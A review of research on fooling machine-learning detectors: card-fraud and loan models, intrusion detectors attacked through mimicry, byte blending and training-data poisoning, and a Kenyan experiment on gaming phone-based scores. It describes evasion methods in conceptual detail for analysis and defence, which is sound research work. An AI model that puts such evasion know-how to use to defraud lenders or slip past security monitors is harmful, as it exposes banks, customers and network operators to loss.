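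The greater problem is that nobody could make these payments. The publishers of the data replaced most of the original measurements with 28 mixtures of them, called principal components, to protect customers' privacy. The attack changed each component directly. In one example, it reduced the amount from €19.73 to €17.53 and moved the time by 2.2 seconds, which would matter little, but it also moved one component from −0.15 to −2.35. Each component may combine the amount with the card's history and other measurements that the thief can't see. There may be no real payment that would produce all 28 new values.

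The method moves every feature by the same number whatever its units, and 2.2 is a small sum of money but a large change in a component. This is a simpler explanation for the tiny changes to time and amount than the one Fok and colleagues give, which is that the attack targets abstract features rather than the raw details of a transaction. Their results show that the two models share weak points in the feature space. To show that a thief could exploit them in the problem space, researchers would need the original measurements and a way to compute the aggregated ones from a real sequence of payments.

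### Do decision trees resist better than neural networks?

FRAUD-RLA's success rates of 28% against a random forest and 97% against a neural network suggest that a bank could gain a lot of protection by choosing a different model. A plausible explanation is that a tree can refuse a payment because the shop has had several recent frauds, whatever the amount. A neural network that combines all the evidence into one score may let an unusually innocent-looking amount outweigh the shop's record, much as good words outweigh bad ones in a spam filter. The experiment did not test this explanation.

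Lunghi and colleagues also used the public card data, where the difference was smaller. They didn't know what the components in that data meant, so they chose at random which ones the thief controlled.

| Share of features the thief controls | Accepted by the forest | Accepted by the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| All | 91% | 93% |
| Three-quarters | 90% to 91% | 94% |
| Half | 89% to 90% | 95% |
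| One quarter | 64% to 69% | 96% |

The forest did better in every row, but it was clearly better only when the thief controlled a quarter of the features. Even then, the forest accepted about two-thirds of the payments. Its advantage on the simulated data may therefore depend on how the simulator creates fraud and how much of the evidence is in features the thief can't control.

The Milan results also appear to favour trees, but differences in how often the detectors raised false alarms could explain the whole ranking. With no defence, a thief with little knowledge stole about five times as much from customers protected by the neural network as from those protected by the random forest. The forest also raised more false alarms, and across all six detectors, the amount this attacker stole rose as false alarms fell. A fair test would have set each threshold so that all six flagged the same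 share of legitimate transfers.

XGBoost is also made of trees, but it flagged almost as few legitimate transfers as the neural network. Customers lost €187,000 with XGBoost and €267,000 with the neural network, a much smaller advantage than the forest's. XGBoost may be more resistant than this difference suggests, because the attacker's surrogate was also an XGBoost model and so may have copied its weaknesses more accurately.

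The best evidence for tree models comes from the detectors defended with adversarial training. Among these, the random forest and XGBoost had the smallest losses against both kinds of attacker, probably because they could separate the altered transfers from genuine ones more easily. XGBoost also needed the smallest amount of artificial fraud in its training. Still, a thief with full knowledge took about €100,000 from each, and *Foe for Fraud* found that a forest can fail on examples made for a linear model. A bank has some reason to prefer trees, which are also often more accurate on this kind of data, but it can't rely on them to stop an attack.

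### False loan applications that still make sense

A loan applicant can't set every feature either, and the values have to agree with one another. Suppose an applicant earns £40,000 a year and pays £12,000 of that on existing debts, so the debt-to-income ratio is 30%. An attack that optimizes only the model's score might raise the income to £60,000 and leave the ratio at 30%. The form would then imply debt payments of £18,000, and a lender who knows about the £12,000 could spot the contradiction. To keep the false application consistent, the attack would also have to lower the ratio to 20%.

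Researchers can add such rules to an attack by freezing the features that an applicant can't alter, keeping each number within a believable range, and recomputing any ratio after its parts change. They can also penalise changes to features that a loan officer is likely to check. Paladini and colleagues describe work by Cartella and colleagues that did something similar for fraud data, with fixed features and a measure of how suspicious a changed record would look to a person. Looking plausible to a person matters more for loans than for card payments, because an employee has time to read an application before the lender pays out.

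*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on models trained on almost 400,000 loans from Lending Club, an American company that matched borrowers with investors. About a fifth of the borrowers had defaulted. The simulated applicants could change six features: income, debt-to-income ratio, outstanding balance on revolving credit such as cards, share of that credit in use, purpose of the loan, and zip code.

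The researchers compared logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer adapted to tabular data, but did not test tree-based models. Three of their attacks calculate which changes would help the applicant. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of fixed size, projected gradient descent takes up to 40 smaller steps within the same limit, and DeepFool searches for the smallest change that reverses the decision. The fourth attack, salt-and-pepper noise, randomly sets some values to their minimum or maximum, which resembles careless errors more than fraud.

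Each cell gives accuracy, followed in brackets by recall, the share of defaulters the model identified. Projected gradient descent isn't shown because its results were within one percentage point of the fast gradient sign method's. "Mixed" means the researchers trained the model on examples of all four attacks as well as ordinary applications.

| Model and training | No attack | Fast gradient sign | DeepFool | Random noise |
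|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 82.3% (75.8%) | 80.1% (65.0%) | 78.4% (56.2%) | 79.3% (73.7%) |
| Logistic regression, mixed | 82.0% (74.6%) | 83.7% (83.4%) | 82.3% (75.9%) | 79.1% (72.2%) |
| Neural network, ordinary | 81.5% (77.3%) | 80.0% (69.8%) | 81.0% (75.1%) | 78.6% (74.8%) |
| Neural network, mixed | 83.4% (71.9%) | 84.2% (75.7%) | 83.1% (70.5%) | 80.7% (69.6%) |
| Transformer, ordinary | 82.4% (75.9%) | 80.4% (65.6%) | 77.4% (50.5%) | 79.5% (73.9%) |
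| Transformer, mixed | 82.5% (75.0%) | 86.5% (95.4%) | 82.6% (75.6%) | 79.9% (72.8%) |

Accuracy understates the harm from the calculated attacks because they changed only the applications of the minority of applicants who went on to default. No attack lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points. The fast gradient sign attack lowered the ordinary logistic regression's accuracy by only 2.2 points. But for every 1,000 defaulters, the model identified 758 before the attack and 650 after it, so the lender would approve 108 more bad loans.

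Limiting the attacks to six features made them much weaker. Area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a model ranks borrowers. A score of 1 means that the model ranks every borrower who repays as safer than every defaulter, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. All three models scored about 0.90 before the attacks. In a preliminary test where the fast gradient sign method could change every feature, the model's AUC fell to 0.78. With the limits in place, it stayed between 0.86 and 0.87.

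Even the limited attacks may assume changes that a lender could easily detect. The step size was a tenth of each feature's range in the data. If incomes in the data ranged from zero to $250,000, any applicant could add $25,000 to their income, which a payslip would contradict. A lender could also get card balances from a credit agency instead of asking the applicant. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks do not fully account for what is feasible, for applicants' motives, or for lenders' checks.

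### What mixed training achieved

Mixed training appears to have made the attacks help the lender. The transformer identified 75.0% of defaulters when they filled in the form truthfully, and 95.4% when they used the fast gradient sign method. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the method changes features by a fixed amount, so the model partly learns to recognise the change. Similarly, if every dishonest applicant added exactly $25,000 to their income, a lender who knew the usual pattern of incomes could notice the shift, but might miss an applicant who added $15,000.

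In the logistic regression test, the changes used to attack the retrained model seem to have been calculated against a different model, probably the original one. An attack calculated from a logistic regression model's own weights moves every defaulter's score towards approval, so it can only lower recall or leave it unchanged, but the retrained model's recall rose from 74.6% to 83.4% under attack. The test resembles the one in which Lowd and Meek's retrained spam filters detected words from lists already used in training. It shows that the lender can retrain a model to detect a known attack, but not that it would withstand applicants who had adapted to the new model.

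The neural network improved partly because it approved more applicants, including ones who would default. After mixed training, its accuracy on truthful applications rose from 81.5% to 83.4%, but the share of defaulters it identified fell from 77.3% to 71.9%. Approving more applicants raises accuracy when most of them repay, but a lender that loses much more on a default than it earns on a good loan might prefer the original model.

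The DeepFool figures are also unstable. In a second set of results in the paper's appendix, the ordinary transformer identified 60% of defaulters under this attack instead of 51%, and the neural network 64% instead of 75%. The figures differ too much between the two sets to support a ranking of the three models. The gains from training on the fast gradient sign method are more reliable, because they appeared for every model in both sets.

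Training on calculated attacks gave models little protection against random noise, and training on random noise did not help against calculated attacks. Mixed training was the best compromise for a lender that did not know which kind of attack to expect, although it too did little against noise.

Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the experiment on loans from Prosper, another American lending platform, where defaults were much harder to predict. The neural network's AUC fell from 0.70 without an attack to 0.59 under the fast gradient sign method and 0.55 under DeepFool. After mixed training, its AUC was 0.76 under both attacks and remained 0.70 on truthful applications. The attacks did more damage to the neural network on the Prosper data than on the Lending Club data, so a lender can't judge its own risk from another lender's test.

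A car insurer could adapt these experiments by letting simulated drivers change their stated mileage but not the claims history that the insurer can check. It would need to count lost premiums, because a test that counts only changed decisions would miss drivers who understate their mileage but would have been insured anyway. If 1,000 such drivers each save £60, the insurer loses £60,000. A lender that uses the score to set an interest rate would likewise need to count lost interest.

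## Laboratory attacks on network intrusion detectors

An intruder's own software produces the traffic that a network intrusion detector examines, so the intruder can change far more of the input than a card thief can. But the traffic still has to control a machine, copy files or overload a server, and the intruder seldom learns how the detector classified it.

Signature detection compares traffic with patterns from known attacks, such as a string of bytes that a particular piece of malware always sends. It raises few false alarms but misses attacks that nobody has recorded. Attackers can also evade it by slightly varying a recorded attack, which Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, call "child's play". Anomaly detection flags departures from ordinary activity, so it can catch new attacks, but it also flags many harmless events because ordinary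 activity varies so much.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a company's network carries one million connections a day, ten of them malicious, and the detector has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It flags about 1,000 legitimate connections a day. Even if it catches all ten malicious ones, 99% of its alarms are false. The table shows the effect of other false-alarm rates, assuming the detector still catches every malicious connection and an analyst needs five minutes for each alarm.

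| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Analysts' hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 834 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 84 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% | 9 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% | 2 |

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, argue that operators rarely used anomaly detection, despite many years of research on it, partly because errors have serious consequences. A company with one analyst could investigate roughly the number of alerts in the third row of the table, so it would have to raise its threshold until only about 100 legitimate connections a day exceeded it. In practice, the detector would then miss some of the ten attacks. To pass, an intruder's traffic would only have to look less strange than the day's 100 strangest legitimate connections.

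### Hiding harmful actions among ordinary ones

Wagner and Soto attacked pH, an anomaly detector that monitors the programs on one computer rather than network traffic. It tracks system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening or reading a file. During training, pH learns which runs of six calls are normal for a program. It then slows the program down when unfamiliar runs appear, doubling the delay for each additional unfamiliar run among the last 128 calls.

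Suppose a simpler detector remembers pairs of system calls and has seen "read, close", "close, open" and "open, write". An attack that reads and then writes produces an unfamiliar pair, "read, write". If the attacker inserts a pointless "close" and "open" between them, the detector sees only familiar pairs and the attack does the same harm. Wagner and Soto called this a mimicry attack. They found that almost any system call could serve as padding, because an attacker can make the call with no effect and pH ignores whether calls succeed.

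Wagner and Soto trained the intrusion detector pH on a file-transfer server during two days of large downloads, then wrote a program to search for a disguised version of an existing attack. The search failed at first because three of the attack's system calls never occurred in normal operation. They therefore changed the attack to add an administrator's account instead of opening an interactive session, so that it no longer needed those three calls. The search then found a sequence of more than 130 calls, only eight of which carried out the attack. The sequence contained no runs of calls that were unfamiliar to pH, so making pH more sensitive to unfamiliar runs could not have stopped it.

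The researchers checked this sequence against the record of normal behaviour but never ran the finished attack, and they tested only one program on one system. They also assumed that the attacker had already taken control of the program unnoticed and could predict most of what pH had learned. They recommend keeping the record as small and precise as possible, so that an attacker has less normal behaviour to imitate. However, a smaller record is more likely to omit legitimate behaviour, which causes more false alarms.

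### Blending into web traffic

Fogla and Lee (2006), in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, used mimicry to attack PAYL, a detector that learns how often each byte occurs in ordinary packets, the small units in which networks carry data. Malicious code contains bytes that are rare in web traffic, so PAYL can detect it even when the attacker encrypts it differently for each victim. In a blending attack, the attacker encodes the malicious code in bytes that are common in ordinary traffic, then pads the packet with bytes that bring the overall frequencies closer to normal.

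The experiment used 15 days of web traffic, or 4.7 million packets. PAYL was trained on the first 14 days, and the simulated attacker learned from part of the last day. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the attack could evade PAYL in two packets of 730 bytes each. Packets of 418 bytes left less room for padding, so the attacker had to spread the code over eight of them. A stricter version of PAYL, which counts pairs of bytes, required at least three 730-byte packets. No known method can find the best disguise efficiently in every case, but against the version that counts single bytes, standard optimization software came within 0.2% of the best in an average of 6.5 seconds.

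A 1% false-alarm rate would be very high for a real operator. At that rate, PAYL would flag about 3,100 legitimate packets a day if it checked every packet in this traffic. An operator who could not investigate that many would raise the threshold, and Fogla and Lee point out that more disguised attacks would then pass. Their test therefore understates the danger, although it also overstates it by assuming that the attacker knows how the detector works and has a sample of the protected network's traffic. The attack is also less relevant now because encryption hides the contents of most web traffic from detectors like PAYL.

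### Teaching a detector to accept more

An attacker can also change what a detector learns as normal. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a detector that monitors traffic volume on the links of a large backbone network. The detector uses principal components to learn how these volumes usually rise and fall together, and flags changes that do not fit. The simulated attacker sends extra traffic along a chosen route while the detector is learning. The detector then learns large swings on that route as normal, so it may miss a later attempt to overload a machine with traffic sent along it.

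Moderate amounts of extra traffic substantially improved the attacker's chance of escaping detection. The researchers also tested a slower version, called "boiling frog", in which the attacker adds a little more traffic each week. A simpler, hypothetical detector that flags any volume more than 15% above last week's peak would never catch an attacker who raises the peak by 10% a week, even though the accepted volume would more than double in eight weeks. The thief in the Milan bank study exploited the same weakness, as each accepted transfer made a larger one look less unusual.

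Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the detector's statistics with ones that respond less to extreme values, and poisoning had little effect on this version. Unlike the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, the poisoning attack doesn't require anyone to label data, because the detector learns from whatever traffic arrives.

### Numbers that no traffic could produce

Many newer detectors classify flow records, which summarise each connection in a few dozen numbers, instead of reading the packets themselves. Researchers can attack such a model in the feature space by changing those numbers directly, but an intruder has to work in the problem space, by sending different packets. The invented example below shows the difference. An infected computer sends ten packets to a server over nine seconds, and an algorithm calculates which numbers would make the model classify the connection as harmless.

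| Feature | Original flow | Numbers that fool the model | Closest flow the intruder can send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets sent | 10 | 10.4 | 10 |
| Bytes sent | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Average packet size, in bytes | 100 | 80 | 140 |
| Duration, in seconds | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Average gap between packets, in seconds | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.67 |
| Bytes received | 5,000 | 3,500 | 5,000 |
| Protocol number | 6 | 6.4 | 6 |

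No real connection could have the values in the third column. Packets can't be sent in fractions such as 0.4, and protocol 6.4 does not exist. Ten packets totaling 1,400 bytes must average 140 bytes, and a shorter connection with the same number of packets must have shorter gaps between them. The intruder can add 40 bytes to each packet and send them faster, which gives the values in the last column. But this raises the average packet size and shortens the gaps, the opposite of the changes the algorithm computed for those two features. These side effects could make the connection look more suspicious than the original.

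Even the last column describes a usable attack only if the receiving program ignores the added bytes. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) gives the example of an attack that sends hostile commands to a database. Changing the contents of its packets will most likely break the commands, and a packet with an incorrect header never reaches the program. An intruder must also guess which features the detector uses and how it rescales them, or the changes may not affect the detector's score.

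They also treat the volume and timing of replies as features an attacker can't change, because the target's system determines them. This is true when someone attacks a company's web server from outside. It is less true when an infected computer reports to its controller, since the attacker usually runs the machine that sends the replies and can change them too.

### Whether evasion is practical

elShehaby and Matrawy first circulated their paper in 2023 and revised it in March 2026. They do not claim that evasion is impossible. Their argument is that most published attacks require things an outsider cannot get, above all access to the model's numbers or decisions. An intrusion detector sends its alerts to the operator's staff, so an intruder has no equivalent of the spammer's test inbox. If an intruder has enough control to read those alerts, the network has a bigger problem than evasion.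 This objection is weaker against a detector that blocks connections automatically, because the intruder can see that a connection has failed, though not always why.

elShehaby and Matrawy also tested whether retraining makes an attacker's knowledge go out of date. They used flow records from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of attacks that researchers staged on a test network. They trained three detectors: an ordinary neural network, a convolutional network and a linear support vector machine. The simulated attacker had full knowledge of each detector on the first day and could change its features directly. The researchers then retrained the detectors daily on a random sample of all the data so far, without adding any attacked examples, while the attacker kept using first-day knowledge.

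The table shows results for projected gradient descent, a multi-step attack. Each cell gives recall, followed in brackets by precision.

| Detector | No attack | Attack with current knowledge | Knowledge one day old | Knowledge two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 100% (99.5%) | 50.1% (99.9%) | 89.6% (99.6%) | 86.1% (99.5%) |
| Convolutional network | 100% (99.4%) | 92.0% (55.1%) | 96.9% (90.0%) | 98.2% (96.1%) |
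| Support vector machine | 100% (99.6%) | 0% (0%) | 100% (99.6%) | 100% (99.6%) |

One day of retraining undid most of the damage, and the results were similar for the two other attacks the researchers tried. But the neural network still missed about one malicious flow in ten, and a second retraining did not help. The convolutional network's main problem was false alarms, but these arose because the researchers also altered legitimate flows, which an intruder can't normally do.

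The support vector machine's complete recovery is surprising because its training data overlapped from day to day and attacks often transfer even between different types of model, as Fok and colleagues found with card payments. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the recovery to shifts in the models' weights, but three days of data from one test network are too little to show that such shifts would usually be large enough. Daily retraining also requires fresh, correctly labelled traffic. The researchers had labels because the dataset's creators launched the attacks themselves, but a company that missed an intrusion would probably label it as ordinary traffic.

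An intruder may also have to evade detection several times, because an intrusion can involve several connections and any of them could give it away. A spammer, by contrast, can profit if one message in a hundred arrives. If each of five connections has an independent 50% chance of escaping detection, all five escape about 3% of the time. Detecting one of them is less useful, however, if the real alarm is among a thousand false ones.

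### A smaller network as a defence

In May 2026 the same researchers studied whether a detector could resist attacks through its design alone. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) reports tests of about 2,200 neural network configurations on a corrected version of the same dataset. The networks had one to five hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, and used 12 to 123 features. The attacker again had full knowledge and changed the features directly.

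Attacks succeeded more often against deeper networks and, beyond 30 features, against networks with more features. The best design had one hidden layer, about 30 features and the ReLU activation function, which turns negative values into zero. When the attacker could move every feature by half a standard deviation, under 30% of attacks on this network succeeded. Over 50% succeeded against networks with four or five hidden layers, all 123 features and adversarial training. With other activation functions, attacks on the deep networks succeeded almost every time.

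Some networks were easier to attack with 12 features than with 30, even though using fewer features plausibly helps by leaving the attacker fewer numbers to change. This was because each of the 12 had so much influence on the network's output. Cutting the features to 12 also reduced recall on unaltered traffic to about 95% for the networks with one or two hidden layers.

The benefit of ReLU is more doubtful. The attacks use gradients, which measure how the model's error would change if each feature changed slightly. Where ReLU outputs zero, small changes have no effect, so the gradient doesn't show which way to change the features. elShehaby and Matrawy call this gradient masking and count it as a strength, but it may only hide the model's weak points from this type of attack. An attacker could still find them by trial and error, or by computing the attack on a surrogate model with a different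 activation function. The study tested neither method.

False alarms also make the small network look less attractive. Its precision on unaltered traffic was 99.1%, against 99.98% for a five-layer network with the same 30 features and no adversarial training. About 6% of the test flows seem to have been malicious, which would mean roughly 600 false alarms per million legitimate flows for the small network and about a dozen for the large one. For the company with one analyst, that difference could matter more than resistance to an attacker who knows every weight in the model.

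### Experiments that alter real traffic

The strongest evidence against the claim that these attacks are impractical comes from researchers who changed packets instead of feature values. elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed work published since 2022 and judged three such attacks the most realistic, though they found a weakness in each.

*Adv-Bot* (2023), by Debicha and colleagues, describes the most ambitious of these attacks, which disguises a botnet's traffic. The attacker trains a surrogate model on traffic captured from infected machines and never queries the real detector. The attack changes only a connection's duration, packet count and byte count, all of which the botnet controls, and checks that the result is still valid traffic. This answers the objection that altered features correspond to no real connection. elShehaby and Matrawy criticize the paper's assumptions about what the attacker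 knows. The experiment gives the attacker half of the target's training data, which no one could collect just by monitoring a few infected computers. A botnet's owner might have plenty of malicious traffic, but would lack the target's legitimate traffic and its labels.

Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024), in *When Adversarial Perturbations Meet Concept Drift*, assumed an attacker with almost no knowledge of the detector. The attacker controls an infected machine inside an organisation and adds between 1 and 100 random bytes to some of its packets, without any feedback. Anyone who controls the machine could do this, and the packets remain valid. Retraining the detector is unlikely to stop the attack, because the attack doesn't depend on knowing the model. However, random padding can make malicious traffic easier to detect, just as random words made spam easier to catch. The padding's effect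 varied between models, and some changes had no statistically significant effect on detection.

Ennaji and colleagues (2025) tried to replace the missing feedback with indirect signs, such as response times, processor use and dropped packets. Their attacker uses these signs to infer how the detector is reacting and gradually adjusts the size and timing of packets. Because the signs also change with ordinary network load, the attacker needs many observations over a long period, which gives the operator more time to notice the attack. An intruder who expects a large ransom might accept the delay, but would also need unusual access to measure the detector's processor use.

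These experiments show that intruders can disguise traffic without breaking it, which refutes the strongest version of the sceptics' case. They do not show that an outsider could do so reliably. The attack that used a good surrogate model needed data that outsiders rarely have. Random padding needs no such data and almost no effort, so an intruder might still try it, but its results were unpredictable, and a failed attempt may lead the operator to the infected machine.

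### What test networks leave out

Most of this evidence depends on public datasets that researchers created by staging attacks on test networks. In 2010, Sommer and Paxson complained that the field still relied on data about ten years old. The CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset is now eight years old, and researchers have found errors in its labels and in how it calculates features. Even with correct labels, it would not be representative, because scripts generated much of its ordinary traffic. A real company's network carries traffic from new software, misconfigured printers and employees who suddenly copy thousands of files for good reasons.

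The mix of traffic is also unrealistic. In the retraining experiment, about half of the flows were malicious, and the neural network's precision of 99.5% implies that it flagged about 0.5% of legitimate flows. On the company network with ten malicious connections in a million, the same detector would raise 5,000 false alarms a day, and only one alarm in 500 would be real. The company would have to raise the alarm threshold before using the detector. That would make evasion easier, but nobody who attacked the original detector measured by how much.

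## A field experiment in Kenya on manipulating a credit-style score

In a laboratory attack, researchers decide which features the simulated attacker can change and how hard each change is. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, instead paid people in Nairobi to change how they used their phones and measured how hard each change was. They then tested whether a scoring rule trained on these measurements would stay accurate when people could read it. The paper is the latest version of *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020).

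The experiment imitated digital credit, in which an app collects data on how a borrower uses a phone and a model turns the data into a credit score. By one 2018 estimate, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. A borrower who learns that the lender favours people who make many calls can make more calls. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they paid people for appearing to have some trait, such as a high income.

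### Weekly payments for using a phone differently

The researchers recruited 1,557 adult smartphone owners. Each installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and location. Every Wednesday the app offered a new challenge, and the researchers sent participants their earnings by mobile money a week later. The study ran for 27 weeks and ended in January 2020.

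In control weeks, participants received a fixed sum whatever they did, so the researchers could observe their natural behaviour. In other weeks, the researchers set challenges that each paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. They chose the behaviour and the amount at random, and a few challenges deducted money instead.

In the last eight weeks, the payment depended on a full prediction rule. A participant could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app "guessed" from their phone use that they had a high income. Some participants saw only the trait and the maximum payment, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn for different numbers of calls and texts. Nobody who had seen the formula for a trait later received the version without it. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust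 Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) gives an example formula that paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made.

### Reward divided by cost

Suppose a person normally sends x₀ texts a week and a rule pays β cents for each text. The researchers assume that the cost of departing from a habit grows with the square of the change, so someone who sends x texts gains

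βx − ½c(x − x₀)²

where c is the manipulation cost. The first extra text costs almost nothing, and each one after that costs c cents more than the one before. The person stops when the next text would cost as much as it pays, which happens when c(x − x₀) = β. The best number of texts is therefore

x = x₀ + β/c

Each extra outgoing text in a week costs the sender an estimated 0.035 cents more than the one before, so a reward of 1 cent per text should produce 1/0.035, or about 29, extra texts a week. They earn the sender 29 cents and cost about 14 cents in money and effort. For outgoing calls, the increase is 0.48 cents per call, so the same reward should produce only about two extra calls.

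| Behaviour | Manipulation cost (cents per action squared) | Extra actions a week for 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with someone not in the contact list | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Number of different people who send a text | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Incoming calls and texts cost more to change than outgoing ones because someone else has to cooperate. Payments had almost no effect on more complicated measures, such as how much the number of texts varies from day to day. The estimated cost of changing some of these measures runs into the millions or billions, but only because the researchers could not detect a response and their method raises the estimates when the data are weak.

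People who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier to change their behaviour, and a person at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy as a person at the 10th.

The estimates of individual costs are uncertain. In a direct comparison, each extra cent per text raised the number of texts sent by 24.5, close to the 29 that the formula gives. But the standard error, a measure of chance variation, is 16, so the true effect could be close to zero. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2018), an earlier version revised in July 2023, gave a standard error of only 3.2 for the same estimate. The 2025 calculation allows for the similarity between one person's behaviour in different weeks. Across all behaviours, the evidence that people did more of what they were paid for remains very strong.

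Responses were also roughly proportional to the reward, as the formula requires, but people seemed to react less to deductions than to payments. This difference makes the predictions for income less reliable, because the income rules deduct money for texts.

### Two rules for guessing income

The ordinary rule came from LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops weak features. The researchers fitted it to behaviour in control weeks and allowed it at most three features. To train the robust rule, they calculated how people would respond to each possible set of weights, then chose the weights that would give the smallest error after that response. With one feature, this means minimising the average of

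[y − α − β(x₀ + β/cᵢ)]²

where y is the payment a person should receive given their actual income, α is a fixed amount and cᵢ is that person's manipulation cost. As in Frankel and Kartik's model, the harm comes from differences between people's costs.

| Feature | Manipulation cost | Ordinary rule, cents per action | Robust rule, cents per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
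| Texts received | 0.037 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received from 6pm to 10pm | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | +0.625 | +0.542 |

High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls but cuts the penalty on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters. This penalty should lead a typical person to send 0.395/0.035, or about 11, fewer texts a week under the ordinary rule, but only three fewer under the robust rule.

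### What openness cost

The researchers measured error as the gap between what a rule paid and what it should have paid. They squared each person's gap, averaged the squares and took the square root, so large mistakes count for more than small ones.

| Error in dollars | Ordinary, secret | Ordinary, open | Robust, secret | Robust, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, predicted | 3.57 | 3.88 | 3.58 | 3.59 |
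| Income, measured | 3.55 | 3.68 | 3.53 | 3.48 |
| All eight traits, measured | 3.78 | 4.64 | 3.71 | 4.13 |

The first row comes from the cost model and describes rules that the researchers refitted after the experiment, when they found that their computer search had not reached the best cost estimates. The other rows show results for the rules that participants actually faced. Björkegren and colleagues say the error mattered little because the median robust rule they used should have achieved 90% of the improvement available from the refitted one.

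For income, the model predicted that publishing the ordinary rule would add 30 cents to the error and that publishing the robust rule would add almost nothing. The measured errors fit this pattern, but the experiment had only 90 participant-weeks under the published ordinary rule and 74 under the published robust rule. A difference in error this large between the two published rules could easily arise by chance (p = 0.495).

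The predicted 30 cents also depends on a few people with extreme responses in the model. By the formula, a typical participant's response to the refitted ordinary rule would change the payment by only about 9 cents, so most of the added error has to come from people predicted to respond far more strongly. The researchers acknowledge that the model sometimes overestimates the error of ordinary rules. For all eight traits together, it predicted an error of $7.78 when the ordinary rules were open, but the measured error was $4.64.

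The pooled results are stronger because they cover about 1,300 participant-weeks under each type of open rule. They combine income, intelligence, marital status, technical skill and several measures of social contact and phone activity. Publishing the ordinary rules raised the error by 23%, while switching to robust rules and publishing those raised it by 9.3%. The robust open rules had an 11% smaller error than the ordinary open rules, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021).

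In the 2023 version, Björkegren and colleagues estimated the loss in performance from openness at 17% for ordinary rules and 6% for robust ones. The main analysis in that version left out some weeks with technical faults, while the 2025 figures include every week with usable data, which may account for the change. The 9.3% figure also comes from comparing an open robust rule with a secret ordinary one. Open robust rules had an 11% larger error than secret robust ones.

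The 23% is probably too high for a typical trait. The researchers chose traits partly because the ordinary and robust rules for them differed, a criterion they had not preregistered. They note that this tends to select rules that are sensitive to manipulation. For income and intelligence alone, the 2023 version reported that openness raised the ordinary rules' error by only 3%.

The results were less clear in a further check, which excluded people whom the researchers had previously paid to change one of the behaviours in a rule, since they might have learned from the practice. The open robust rules still did better than the open ordinary ones, with an error of $4.11 against $4.68. But the ordinary rules had a larger error when secret, $5.12, so openness appeared to help them. That last figure is imprecise, and nobody would expect publication to improve a rule that people want to game. Still,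 the experiment is better evidence that robust rules work than of exactly how much error openness adds.

Secrecy seems to have worked mainly because people guessed wrong. Under secret rules, 39% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75% under open rules. People trying to look rich without seeing the formula sent more texts and made fewer calls on average, which lowered their payments, although the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

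### Cheaper ways to get a similar rule

An operator might drop every feature that seems easy to change. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this for income by allowing LASSO to use only the half of the features measured as hardest to change. The predicted error was $3.60 whether the rule was secret or open, 1 cent more than the robust rule's error when open. For intelligence, the restricted rule did no better than the ordinary one because it lost too many useful features. The operator would also need to know which features to drop.

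The researchers also asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to guess the costs. Their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs and greatly understated the differences between behaviours. The answers implied costs of 3.8 for an outgoing text and 5.4 for an outgoing call, while the experiment found 0.035 and 0.48. Yet a robust income rule trained on these guesses had a predicted error of $3.64 when open, achieving about four-fifths of the improvement from using measured costs. The guesses brought no improvement for predicting intelligence. Even rough cost estimates can therefore help if they identify the few features that do the most damage.

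Retraining an ordinary rule was less dependable than using the robust one. In simulations that used the measured costs, the ordinary rule performed almost as well as the robust one after about four rounds of retraining, then got worse again. When predicting intelligence, it ended up less accurate than before any retraining.

### Why loans might differ

The scores in this experiment contained little information even before anyone manipulated them. Ten features of phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, which reduces the error by only about 1% compared with paying everyone the same amount. Most of the roughly $3.50 of error in the income results is therefore unrelated to manipulation. Because the benefit of using the data is so small, a little gaming can eliminate it. Lenders with better data have more accuracy to lose, but gaming would have to be more extensive to make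 their scores useless.

Average payments were between $3 and $4 a week, similar to a typical Kenyan digital loan of $4.80 at the time. Participants kept the money, though, while borrowers are supposed to repay a loan. An honest borrower might value a $5 loan at much less than $5, but someone who doesn't intend to repay it gains the full amount. A lender would therefore face the strongest manipulation from the applicants it most wants to refuse, and the experiment had no such group.

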